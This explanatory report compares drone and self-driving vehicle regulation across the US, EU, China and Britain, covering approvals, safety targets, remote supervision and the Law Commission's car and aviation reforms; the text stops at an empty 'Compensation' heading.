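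State permits can matter more than federal powers. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following year.

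A federal exemption doesn't replace state permission. After receiving its exemption, Zoox was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The U.S. Department of Transportation published a national strategy, *America Leads* (2026), in September 2026. Its goals are safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation and corridors that work across state lines. The strategy is guidance and creates no binding duties. It replaces the department's earlier policy statements, including the 2016 guidelines on which the Wiley lawyers based their convergence forecast. Those guidelines had raised the possibility of federal approval before sale. Fischer (2026) notes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the new strategy instead promotes acceptance of American self-certification abroad. The FAA's proposed Part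 108 would let more drone makers certify their own products, so any convergence is now towards the self-certification model used for cars.

The strategy also leaves the division between federal and state powers unchanged. The department sees a link between the two, since a traffic offence by a driverless car may also be evidence of a safety defect. There is currently no federal driving standard, but one would probably limit what states could require, because federal vehicle standards override state standards on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance.

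In July 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy proposed that Congress create a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, end "restrictive deployment caps", and require companies to have safety management systems. A House committee has advanced the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill that includes a national framework for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks. Rep. Kevin Mullin introduced a separate bill that would require companies to run an emergency hotline and keep their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of a notice.

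Baker Donelson judged that efforts in Congress to write a broader "equivalent safety" framework had stalled. The House passed a general bill on driverless cars in 2017, but the Senate never passed it. The current bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Type approval in the European Union

A European carmaker applies to one national authority for approval, which is then valid in the other member states. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the requirements for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area, vehicles that travel between fixed points, and automated valet parking.

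Unlike American regulators, the authority examines the driving system. The maker has to define the operational design domain and explain how the car will recognise its limits and reach a minimal risk condition. The authority audits the maker's safety management and checks its evidence, which can include simulations. The car is also tested on a track and on public roads. After launch, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

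The regulation includes an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. If a maker sold 1,500 cars and each drove 5,000 hours a year, the fleet would drive 7.5 million hours and, if it just met the target, cause an average of 0.75 deaths a year. No test programme before launch could measure such a low rate directly, so the authority has to judge the maker's methods and reasoning, as a drone regulator does with a SORA application.

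The figure of 1,500 is also the legal limit, because the regulation initially applied only to small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In a March 2025 action plan for the car industry, the Commission promised to lift the limit, starting with automated parking. The American limit of 2,500 applies only to cars that lack required equipment, so Waymo can expand its converted fleet without any federal cap. The European limit applies to fully automated cars whether or not they have pedals. It therefore better limits the risk from unproven driving software, but it also holds back proven systems.

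Even after type approval, member states decide which roads a car may operate on, much as American states do. Germany did so early, with a 2021 law that allows driverless vehicles in areas that a state authority has approved. A "technical supervisor" outside the vehicle must be able to switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it constantly. The job resembles the flight coordinator's under the proposed Part 108. The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries even without fault, up to €10 million per accident, twice the usual limit.

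The AI Act largely excludes vehicles, so it adds little to these rules. Britain, outside the EU, has its own statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

### The UN rules

Many of Europe's technical car rules come from the UN vehicle forum. Its first binding regulation on automated driving, No. 157, covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways. It initially limited the system to 60 km/h but has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023.

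The broader rules of June 2026, which take effect in January 2027, also cover systems that need no human driver. Manufacturers will have to run a safety management system, support their safety case with tests, and monitor their vehicles in use. Regulation 2022/1426 takes a similar approach, so European authorities should find these requirements familiar.

The effect of the 2026 text is less certain in the United States and China. Neither country belongs to the UN agreement under which members recognise one another's type approvals. Both belong to the agreement on global technical regulations, under which a country that votes for a text must consider it through its own procedures but doesn't have to adopt it. NHTSA helped shape the text, according to Fischer. But the text relies heavily on audits and on a maker's overall safety argument, and NHTSA would struggle to turn these into the objective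 tests that American law requires.

### China's pilots and permits

China has mostly regulated self-driving cars through pilot programmes. Cities license companies to test on particular roads with a safety driver. A company that does well can carry passengers, then charge them, and eventually remove the driver. Shenzhen, Wuhan and Beijing have since passed their own regulations on these vehicles.

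China's national government decides which automated cars carmakers can sell. In November 2023 four ministries began a pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, in which a carmaker and an operator apply together. The industry ministry assesses the vehicle, and approved cars may drive themselves only in specified places. The government chose nine carmaker-operator groups in June 2024 and issued the first two Level 3 permits in December 2025. One allowed a Changan car to drive itself in congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other allowed an Arcfox car, made by the state-owned company BAIC, to drive itself on certain Beijing roads at up to 80 km/h.

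China's transport ministry has further guidelines for robotaxis. With a city's consent, fully automated taxis can use remote safety staff if there is at least one person for every three cars. American federal rules set no such ratio.

China's mandatory national standards on cybersecurity, software updates and data recording for automated driving began to apply to new vehicle types in January 2026. China also uses recalls. In March 2025 three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering. The system was Level 2, so the driver remained responsible. That September the market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 SU7s, which Xiaomi carried out through a software update.

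Location is an important criterion in China's rules for both drones and self-driving cars. A small drone can fly without permission only in designated airspace, and a self-driving car can operate only on designated roads. Different authorities issued the two sets of rules, so the similarity probably comes more from how the Chinese government usually introduces new technology than from any common law on autonomy.

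### Fleets and safety records

Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses covered 3,067 vehicles, so its fleet was in the thousands by the start of 2026. By July 2026 the leading operators together provided hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, according to Fischer. The truck company Aurora planned to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

The size of Tesla's robotaxi fleet is harder to establish. In September NHTSA estimated that there were 1,000 Cybercabs, but ABC News reported only dozens on the streets of Austin at the launch. In October NHTSA again estimated 1,000, this time for Cybercabs and Tesla's Model Y robotaxis combined. The Chinese company Pony.ai had 1,159 robotaxis at the end of 2025 and aimed for more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. American controls on Chinese vehicle software largely keep such companies out of the US market.

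Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have been on similar roads. Cathy Chase, a road safety campaigner, told Axios that there was no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles are safe, which goes too far in Waymo's case. But Waymo ran the study itself, and the distance is too short to compare deaths. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would probably have caused one or none over that distance.

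The result also applies only to Waymo's system in the cities it then served. Tesla's system uses only cameras, while Waymo's also uses radar and lidar. American regulators have no common test for comparing the two systems until NHTSA finishes its driving standard.

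## Whether drones and self-driving cars pose the same safety problem

Differences in how drones and self-driving cars endanger people would be enough to explain why they have separate rules. If the dangers are much the same, path dependence is the better explanation, and the case for a single law is stronger. The two machines are similar in some tasks and different in others, so it helps to compare them one task at a time.

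Engineers describe drones and self-driving cars in similar terms. *Infrastructural Requirements and Regulatory Challenges of a Sustainable Urban Air Mobility Ecosystem* (2023) describes a six-level scale of drone automation that the research firm Drone Industry Insights modelled on the car scale. At Level 4 on either scale, the machine can move itself to a safe state when something fails. But neither scale specifies what the safe state is or how much time the machine has to reach it.

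### Sensing and avoiding others

A van travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, even if it brakes fully at once. If a pedestrian steps into the road 10 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent a collision, so a good automated driving system has to notice the pedestrian on the pavement and slow down beforehand.

A delivery drone usually has more time to avoid a collision than a self-driving van. If a drone cruising at 20 metres per second detects a helicopter a kilometre away, approaching head-on at 60, it has about 12 seconds to move. It will also meet far fewer helicopters than a van meets pedestrians. But the helicopter pilot may be unable to help, because small drones are hard to see, as the Law Commission points out in *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), its report on British aviation law. The drone may therefore have to avoid the collision on its own, whereas a pedestrian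 who sees a van usually steps back.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *The journey to an autonomous transport system* similarly treats decision-making time as a challenge specific to each kind of transport, and safety assurance as one they all share.

The rules of the air and the rules of the road both rely on human judgement, which is a problem because they must be turned into instructions that software can follow. Many of the rules of the air depend on a pilot's discretion or on voice radio, according to *Aviation Autonomy*, and drivers often settle who goes first with a glance or a wave. *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023), by WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, treats the method for converting the rules as common to land, air and sea, but the rules themselves as separate. WMG based these findings on ten working-party meetings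 with more than 30 organisations.

### Losing the link or leaving the permitted conditions

A drone that loses power falls, whereas a van rolls to a stop. A 12 kg delivery drone falling from 60 metres would hit the ground with up to 7,000 joules of energy. A 2.5-tonne van at 50 km/h has more than thirty times as much, but its brakes can remove all of it in about two seconds. The drone has to keep its motors running until it finds somewhere to land. Borson and Xu's fail-safe case showed that two agencies could pursue the same aim by different legal routes, but these physical differences mean that the two vehicles also need different fail-safe manoeuvres.

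Stopping isn't always safe for a van either, since a stopped van may block an ambulance or a live traffic lane. German rules require an automated vehicle to be removed from traffic immediately if its minimal risk condition creates a hazard. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, call this requirement contradictory, because a minimal risk condition always leaves some risk.

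The effect of a lost radio link depends more on how a vehicle and its remote operator divide the work than on whether the vehicle flies. A van that drives itself completely can keep going, but one that needs a remote worker's approval to get around a road closure is stuck. Likewise, a drone that can find and avoid other aircraft by itself loses little when the link fails, while one that relies on its remote pilot to do so loses its main protection. One rule could therefore require either machine to safely finish its journey or end it early without outside help.

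### The part played by a remote human

British and EU law would treat Germany's technical supervisor as a remote pilot if that person oversaw a drone instead of a driverless van, because they could intervene in the flight. *Aviation Autonomy* recommends keeping this definition even for a person who oversees many aircraft and steps in only in exceptional cases. It also recommends giving remote pilots of passenger aircraft most of an airline captain's legal duties.

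Flying does not require this difference in status. If anything, timing favors the opposite arrangement. A remote worker cannot help with a pedestrian who steps out one second away, but might be able to help a drone that has 12 seconds to avoid a helicopter, provided the drone reports the helicopter promptly. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would nonetheless limit coordinators to simple commands.

Both industries want one person to supervise several machines. China has fixed a ratio for its robotaxis, while the Law Commission would let the aviation regulator decide case by case how many aircraft each pilot may handle. WMG concluded that different kinds of transport could share principles of remote operation but that each needed its own standards.

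### Who is exposed to harm

Neither a drone nor a self-driving van carries anyone when it delivers a parcel. The van mainly endangers pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, who know they are near traffic, while the drone endangers people in gardens and playgrounds, who may not know it is overhead. Part 108 would ban flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

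The worst cases also differ. A van rarely kills more than a few people in one crash, but a drone that brought down a passenger aircraft could kill everyone on board. Regulators have good reason to treat a very unlikely disaster differently from a steady number of smaller crashes, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

### Two yardsticks for safety

Aviation regulators usually ask for an "equivalent level of safety". As *Aviation Autonomy* explains it, an autonomous aircraft must not put people, property or other airspace users at greater risk than a crewed aircraft doing the same type of operation. The idea isn't new. In 2016 the White House adviser Terah Lyons said that the FAA was applying exactly the same safety standards to unmanned aircraft as to conventional ones, according to Nextgov's *Should Human-Operated and Automated Vehicles Have to Meet the Same Standards?*

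Car regulators compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Nolte and colleagues found that both the UN lane-keeping regulation and the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles treat a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard.

Both yardsticks compare a machine with the human it replaces, but a parcel drone replaces a delivery van, not a crewed aircraft. A regulator who applied the aviation yardstick literally would compare the drone with a crewed flight that would never have taken place. WMG noticed a similar gap for electric air taxis, because the public can compare self-driving cars with today's road traffic but has no familiar safety record to compare air taxis with.

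Safety standards for self-driving cars have a baseline, but their drafters haven't always agreed on what it is. Nolte and colleagues found that some German rules require automated vehicles to be about as safe as local traffic, some require them to be safer than human-driven vehicles, and some, read literally, allow no danger at all. The UN regulation doesn't tie the comparison to the conditions in which the system works, which matters because a careful driver has fewer fatal crashes per kilometre on a motorway than on a country road.

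The comparison also depends on whether risk is measured per hour or per parcel. SORA's target is no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours, while the EU's target for fully automated vehicles is ten times stricter per hour. But a drone making a ten-kilometre round trip at 20 metres per second is in the air for about eight minutes, while a van averaging 25 km/h in town takes 24 minutes. If each only just met its target, drones would kill one person for every 7 million parcels, and vans would kill one for every 25 million trips, each of which could deliver dozens of parcels. These figures are limits rather than forecasts, but they suggest that European regulators tolerate considerably more risk per parcel from a drone than from a van.

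### How much operating data exists

To be 95% confident that a machine meets such a target, a regulator needs to see about three times the target number of hours without a death. For a driverless van that means 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,500 vans, each driving 5,000 hours a year, would take four years to reach that total.

For the drone it means three million hours, or about 22 million deliveries of the kind described above. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2026), which covers drone delivery across the United States, reports that the busiest hub in any operator's environmental review would make 1,000 deliveries a day. Fifty-nine such hubs would need a year to make that many deliveries.

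Self-driving cars provide more miles to study than drones. Waymo's researchers had 56.7 million driverless miles to study in 2025, while a drone hub making 1,000 ten-kilometre round trips a day would cover about 2.3 million miles a year. A mile of city driving also involves more encounters with other people than a mile of drone flight. However, airlines and manufacturers already share near-miss reports through regulators or independent bodies, and WMG recommends that road transport do the same.

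Regulators are still collecting drone data. The FAA's first BEYOND programme ended in 2025 after finding more problems to solve, according to Daleo. Britain lets drones fly out of sight under controlled conditions in blocks of airspace called temporary reserved areas, partly to gather evidence.

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) concludes that developers need to test on real roads but cannot yet validate a system fully, and that some risk will always remain. WMG adds that nobody can run billions of test scenarios before approval, so regulators also have to audit how the company designs and monitors its machines. The limits of testing and the need for audits apply equally to drones and self-driving vans.

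### One parcel by drone and by van

Suppose a drone or a self-driving van has to carry a parcel five kilometres across a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre. The drone weighs 12 kg with the parcel, measures 1.5 metres across and flies at 60 metres. The van is an ordinary production model with an automated driving system added, and it keeps its pedals and mirrors. In the table, the town is first in Germany, under EU rules, and then in California.

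| | Approvals | Who is answerable | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in Germany | Operational authorisation, EASA's verification of the design, and permission for any restricted zones on the route | The operator, and the remote pilot during the flight | A SORA assessment at level IV, including proof that the parachute works |
| Van in Germany | EU type approval or a German operating permit, then state approval of the roads | The maker for the design, the keeper for running the van, and the technical supervisor for interventions | Safety management audit, track and road tests, and proof that the van adds no significant danger beyond that of local traffic |
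| Drone in California | Air carrier certificate, type certificate or an exemption from it, exemption from the rule that pilots must see and avoid other aircraft, and FAA operations specifications for the area | The certificate holder, and the remote pilot during the flight | FAA checks on the company, a collision avoidance plan, noise data and an environmental review |
| Van in California | No federal approval, but a state deployment permit | The maker, which certifies the van and holds the permit | Self-certification, a description of the operational design domain, a plan for dealing with police, and insurance |

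The American van gets the least scrutiny before launch, although it carries the most energy. The FAA must find the drone company "properly and adequately" equipped and able to operate safely before it can start. A van without pedals or mirrors would need an exemption, like the one NHTSA granted in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle made by Nuro.

The FAA's environmental assessment lets an operator make up to 1,150 drone deliveries a day from a hub without a more detailed noise study if the hub is at least 600 feet from homes and other noise-sensitive places. No hub may be within half a mile of a historic site whose character depends on its setting. Operators also have to check for bald eagle nests.

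Drones make a new kind of noise over quiet streets, so some check is reasonable. But American environmental law requires the review because an FAA approval is a federal action, not because of how much noise drones make. The converted van needs no federal approval, so nobody has to do a comparable review of it.

Part 108 would simplify drone approvals, but the FAA expects deliveries under it to begin one to two years after the final rule.

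Liability depends more on the country than on the type of machine. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the manufacturer as liable in the EU from Level 3 upwards, but this is too simple for Germany, where the keeper is liable without fault for the drone as well as the van, though the financial limits differ. In California, a person injured by either machine would mostly rely on ordinary state injury law.

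### Differences that physics and traffic explain

A drone weighs the same in Germany as in California, so its physical properties can't explain why one country checks its design and another accepts an exemption. Comparing countries helps separate the differences lawmakers have to accept from those they chose.

Physics and traffic explain four of the differences:

- A drone has to stay in the air until it can land, so its safe state involves a manoeuvre, while a van can usually brake.
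- A drone can hurt people anywhere beneath its route, so a regulator needs to know how many live there and what would soften an impact.
- A van meets people constantly and at short range, so its software needs to predict what they will do.
- Other pilots can't easily see a small drone, so aircraft need some electronic means of detecting one another.

The last point is why some signal is necessary, but it doesn't settle who should have to broadcast it, so American regulators and pilots are still arguing about that.

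Other differences come from decisions that lawmakers could change, not from physics. The United States requires prior approval for delivery drones but not for converted vans, while Germany requires it for both. These decisions also include the remote supervisor's legal status, the environmental review and the choice of a crewed aircraft as the drone's baseline.

Approving where vehicles may operate is an intermediate case. Drones can fly almost anywhere, so regulators have a strong reason to control where they go. But Germany also approves the roads that driverless vans may use, so location approval suits both technologies.

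### Requirements that could share one text

The comparison leaves a fairly short list of requirements that one law could apply to both machines, with an annex for each:

| Common requirement | Annex for drones | Annex for driverless vans |
|---|---|---|
| State the operating conditions and detect when they no longer hold | Wind, height, airspace, people below | Road type, speed, weather |
| Reach a safe state without outside help | Return, land or release a parachute | Stop clear of traffic where possible |
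| Run a safety management system that an independent body audits | No special rule needed | No special rule needed |
| Record and report crashes and near misses | Loss of control, passing too close to another aircraft | Contact with people or vehicles, running a red light |
| Stay out of emergency scenes unless invited | Closed airspace | Police signals, cones and flares |
| Name an organisation answerable when no human can intervene | The operator | The maker or operator |

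Drones and self-driving cars can pose similar problems in emergencies. *Aviation Autonomy* recommends that operators use only autonomous drones that can keep away from an ongoing emergency response unless they have permission to enter. In July 2026 American officials told car developers that a vehicle that cannot safely deal with emergency workers "is a danger to the general public", as quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

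WMG supports much of this list, including the common method for defining operating conditions and a common definition of a near miss. It also recommends one safety assurance framework for land, air and sea. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, calls for a common approach across road, rail, sea and air in *Advancing safety in transport through automation*. However, engineers who work across several industries have a professional interest in shared methods, and neither body claims that one set of safety thresholds would work. WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2024) reports that its ideas have been adopted internationally in all three domains, but WMG is describing its own framework.

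An inspector could apply the audit and reporting requirements directly. The other requirements need the annexes, which would contain most of the engineering detail. The common text would therefore be useful mainly for consistent definitions and for machines that fit neither annex, such as pavement robots.

### Observations that would settle the disputes

Injury data could help determine whether drones and self-driving cars need approval before they enter service. Regulators could compare injuries per kilometre in the first year of service for converted American vans and type-approved European ones on similar streets. They could do the same for drones that makers certify under Part 108 and drones flying under European authorisations. If prior approval prevented injuries from drones but not from vans, separate rules would be justified. Differences between companies and cities would make the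 comparison imperfect, but a common reporting format would make it much better.

Regulators could use supervisors' logs to check how much remote humans help. Each entry would record the warning time, the command given and whether it prevented a collision. If people rarely acted in time with either drones or self-driving vans, a rule requiring someone to watch would do little for safety. If they often prevented drone collisions but not van collisions, aviation regulators would have good reason to keep the remote pilot and to question Part 108's limits on manual control.

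The noise dispute is the easiest to settle. Someone could measure the noise of a drone delivery and a van delivery at the same front door and time of day, and regulators could then require a review for both, one or neither.

Choosing a common safety measure would take longest. Regulators would need to know the number of deaths and serious injuries per parcel for drones, driverless vans and vans with human drivers. Until drone companies have made tens of millions of deliveries, they will have too few serious accidents to compare. Near misses are more common and would allow an earlier comparison, but only if aviation and road authorities first agree on what counts as one.

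## How one British law reform body treated cars and aircraft

Several differences between drone law and car law come from choices lawmakers could have made differently. These differences may exist because separate authorities, each with its own habits, wrote the rules. Britain comes close to a test of this explanation because the same body, the Law Commission of England and Wales, reviewed both subjects between 2018 and 2026. The Commission is an independent public body that studies an area of law at the government's request and recommends changes, which Parliament can enact or ignore.

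Because the Commission drafted both schemes, they should be similar if separate drafting caused the differences between car and aircraft rules, or differ for engineering reasons if the machines caused them. The schemes differ on who is responsible for a machine that a person could control but isn't controlling, and most of the reasons the Commission gave were legal.

### The car project

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government's unit for self-driving vehicles, asked for the car review in 2018. The Commission carried it out with the Scottish Law Commission, and they reported in January 2022. According to SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project* (2022), they held three consultations, covering safety and liability, passenger services, and the scheme as a whole.

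The Scottish Law Commission's *Automated vehicles* explains that self-driving cars don't readily fit existing road law because many of its requirements apply to human drivers. In response, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) proposes a new legal test for self-driving, new safety checks and new legal roles.

The most important new role is the authorised self-driving entity, the company that applies to have a car authorised as self-driving and is then responsible for how it drives. If the car does something that would be unsafe or criminal for a human driver, a regulator works with the company to prevent it happening again, and can impose sanctions. The Commissions also wanted companies to face criminal charges for misrepresenting or withholding safety information. California accused Cruise of similar conduct nearly two years later.

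A self-driving car would need authorisation in addition to the ordinary approval that every new car needs, and the regulator would keep checking its performance after launch. Mondaq's *Law Commissions recommend further legislation* reports that the Commissions would require a car to be safe even if the person inside was not monitoring the road.

McCormick (2022), in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*, saw the proposals as a shift from holding human drivers accountable to checking the safety of the system. McCormick, a barrister, had helped write the Bar Council's latest response to the consultation.

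### The user-in-charge

Parliament enacted much of this scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under section 1, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so "safely and legally" using that feature. Whether it passes depends on the location and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways but fail on city streets.

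Once an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat stops being a driver in the usual sense. The Act calls them the "user-in-charge", someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it.

If the car breaks the speed limit at motorway roadworks while the user-in-charge is looking out of the side window, the user-in-charge commits no offence, because the immunity in section 47 of the Act covers the way the vehicle is driven. The regulator would take the matter up with the authorised entity. The same immunity would cover dangerous driving or running a red light.

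Under the Act, the immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so it would not protect someone who was drunk or had no licence. Users-in-charge must still insure the car, check its load and make sure that children wear seat belts. If they take back control and an offence follows from what happened while the car was driving itself, they keep their immunity only if they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver would.

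Some cars will have no user-in-charge, for example because they travel empty or carry only passengers. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that these vehicles need a licensed operator to oversee them, in addition to an authorised entity. An accident could therefore involve two companies, one responsible for the driving software and the other for running the service.

### Slow progress towards driverless services

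Most of the Act cannot work until the government writes detailed regulations. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to put the full scheme into effect in 2027.

Passenger services came first. In April 2026 the government laid regulations for permits before Parliament, and Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, promised independent assessment and monitoring of these services. The rules took effect on 15 May. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) describes other steps taken that summer:

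- In June the government opened a consultation on draft safety principles, which build on the Act's standard of a careful and competent human driver.
- In July it laid regulations that will stop companies from advertising a car as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless it has official recognition as such. They take effect in January 2027.
- A call for evidence on authorisation, data collection and investigations had closed in March, but by late July the government had not responded.

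London's first commercial service did not use the new scheme. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September, with a trained driver in every car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Transport for London (TfL) licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver remains legally responsible while the software drives. By 4 September no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process for driverless services.

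The government grants these permits, but in London it needs TfL's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for TfL to have the licensing power itself. The committee was not convinced that American safety studies would apply to London's streets. It also heard no convincing plan for helping a passenger who is assaulted or taken ill in a driverless car.

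The Commissions' design for cars is therefore law, but the authorised entity and the user-in-charge's immunity have yet to face a real offence.

### The aircraft project

The Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, asked for the second review. The Future Flight Challenge, a research programme that industry and government jointly fund, paid part of the cost. Work began in September 2022, eight months after the car report. This time the Scottish Law Commission did not take part.

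In its first consultation paper, the Law Commission (2024) compared the two projects, both of which required it to recommend laws for circumstances that mostly did not exist yet. It worried that regulating aircraft too late would let old, prescriptive standards hinder innovation, while regulating too early might produce rules that didn't suit the eventual industry. It also said it had its work on cars in mind.

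The similarity is clearest in how the Commission handled levels of automation. An international group of aviation regulators had published a scale from 0 to 5 that applies separately to each function of an aircraft. At Level 3 a human supervises the function. At Level 4 the human does not have to watch but can intervene after an alert. At Level 5 the human cannot intervene in real time.

The Commission found the scale useful for engineers but difficult to turn into law, because the law has to assign responsibility for a whole flight. It preferred a single dividing line, and pointed out that the car legislation also used one, between vehicles that are self-driving and those that are not.

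The Commission set a different threshold for autonomy in aircraft. In its final report of 20 May 2026, it recommended keeping the definition of a remote pilot that Britain inherited from EU law. Under that definition, someone who only monitors an automatic flight is still a remote pilot if they can change its course. The summary of *Aviation Autonomy* acknowledges that this sets a high bar for calling a flight autonomous and a low one for calling it remotely piloted.

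Official guidance deals with the lost-link problem that Shively had found in ICAO's manual. Under it, a flight does not become autonomous when the drone loses its radio link and follows a pre-programmed route home, so the remote pilot's legal status doesn't change each time the signal drops.

### Why the Commission declined a "flight supervisor"

Some people who responded to the Commission expected a new job to develop, in which one person would oversee many aircraft and step in only occasionally. They called this person a flight supervisor. The Commission considered making it a separate legal role, but decided that anyone able to override the aircraft should remain a remote pilot. It gave four reasons:

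- At present it would be difficult to distinguish a flight supervisor from a remote pilot.
- Keeping the existing term is consistent with current drone law and with the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on which international aviation law rests.
- The existing role is sufficient, so a new one is unnecessary.
- Nobody has enough practical experience to define the new role for every kind of flight.

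Most people who responded on the point supported keeping the definition. But some of these reasons are weaker than others.

It is hard to tell the roles apart, since a supervisor might watch one drone closely and ignore nineteen others. But the Automated Vehicles Act makes a similar distinction, between a driver and a user-in-charge, based on whether an authorised feature is driving. Aviation law could base its distinction on whether the operator's permission requires the person to watch continuously. The existing definition also fits awkwardly, because someone who looks at a drone only after an alert is hardly "monitoring its course", though the Commission treats the ability to intervene as enough.

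The Chicago Convention is a better reason for treating aircraft differently from cars. It requires states to keep their aviation rules consistent with ICAO's standards "to the greatest possible extent". States can notify ICAO of differences, but the Commission thought there was little room to do so in practice, because the aviation community treats the standards as the best available. ICAO's standards assume a remote pilot, and British law requires the CAA to act consistently with the treaty.

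This matters most for large aircraft and international flights. ICAO leaves small domestic drone flights to national governments, so Britain could probably create a supervisor for parcel drones without much difficulty abroad. But the Commission wanted one definition for both parcel drones and passenger aircraft, so that definition has to suit the aircraft that the treaty constrains most.

The lack of experience is also a good reason for caution, but it applied to cars too. In 2022 the Commissions defined the role of user-in-charge even though the role did not exist and no one in Britain had experience of it.

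Another explanation is that aviation law depends heavily on the pilot. According to the Law Gazette, the pilot in command may depart from the rules in certain circumstances, and a system that rarely needs a human would require changes to certification, the rules of the air and liability. But road law depends on the driver in much the same way, and the Commissions were willing to rewrite it.

### When nobody can intervene

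If no remote pilot can intervene, responsibility moves towards the operator, the person or organisation running the drone. British law, like EU law, requires the operator of an autonomous drone to assign the remote pilot's duties to somebody. The Commission thought this made little sense, because nobody can prevent a collision if they can't control the aircraft.

It recommended instead requiring the operator to use a drone capable of performing the duties itself. The drone would have to stay within the limits of its authorisation, avoid crewed aircraft and restricted zones, and end the flight if continuing became dangerous. Autonomous drones would also have to carry flight data recorders so that investigators could learn from accidents.

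The two schemes are most alike in basing the law on what the machine can do and making an organisation responsible for it. But car law puts the main duty on the company that obtained the authorisation, which will often be the manufacturer, while the aviation proposal puts it on the company that flies the drone.

The Commission made no formal recommendation about who should take over the pilot's duties on passenger aircraft, because too much was uncertain. It discussed giving them to the operator, to cabin and ground crew, or to a flight supervisor who could not intervene in the flight but would be responsible for matters such as safety briefings. It favoured the operator, who could delegate the practical work.

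The car reforms go furthest beyond the aircraft reforms on switching between human and automatic control. The car legislation sets out in detail who is responsible before and after a person takes over. Drone law does not address switching between remotely piloted and autonomous flight, and the Commission declined to recommend a general change because it lacked information about how this would work and how people would cope with it. If the government allows such switching, the Commission wants the law to state who is responsible before, during and after it.

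### The two designs side by side

| | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Legal dividing line | Can the vehicle drive itself safely and legally? | Can a remote pilot intervene? |
| Person who could take control but hasn't | User-in-charge, immune from driving offences | Remote pilot, responsible for the safe conduct of the flight |
| Organisation responsible | Authorised entity, plus a licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge | Operator, which takes on the pilot's duties when nobody can intervene |
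| Switching control | The Act sets the rules | Left until the government allows it |
| Compensation for victims | The insurer pays first | Strict liability, mainly for the airline or the aircraft's owner |
| Status in late 2026 | Statute, partly in force | Recommendations to the government |

In the second row, both the user-in-charge and the remote pilot can intervene, but only the user-in-charge is protected. This is partly because of who they are. A user-in-charge is usually an ordinary motorist who bought the car for its self-driving feature. Motorists may not regain their concentration in time to prevent a crash, and prosecuting them for the software's mistakes would be unfair. A remote pilot is more likely to be a trained worker whose job is to supervise the flight.

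That explanation fails for vehicles with nobody inside. One trained worker could oversee driverless delivery vans while another at the next desk oversees parcel drones, and each could send an instruction when the software signals a need for help. The Act makes a licensed company responsible for overseeing the vans. The worker overseeing the drones is a remote pilot with personal legal duties, although the operator has duties too.

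The Commission leaned towards regulating companies even for remotely driven cars, although a remote driver steers the car and so resembles a traditional remote pilot more than a user-in-charge does. BVRLA's *Law Commission advice on remote driving* reports the Commission's two main options. In the short term, a company would submit a safety case and obtain special permission for the vehicle. In the long term, it would need a licence as an "entity for remote driving operation".

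The Commission was also willing to leave details to the aviation regulator. Most people who wanted a limit on the number of aircraft per remote pilot did not want the law to fix the figure, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*. The Commission agreed that a fixed figure could be arbitrary and might hold back a new industry.

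Passenger flights are a better example of technology affecting the law. A taxi can pull over if a passenger becomes violent, but an aircraft has to land first. The Commission recommended that passengers always be able to contact a crew member, and that the remote pilot be able to authorise one passenger to restrain another. In an emergency, passengers could act without permission if they couldn't reach the pilot.

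### Compensation

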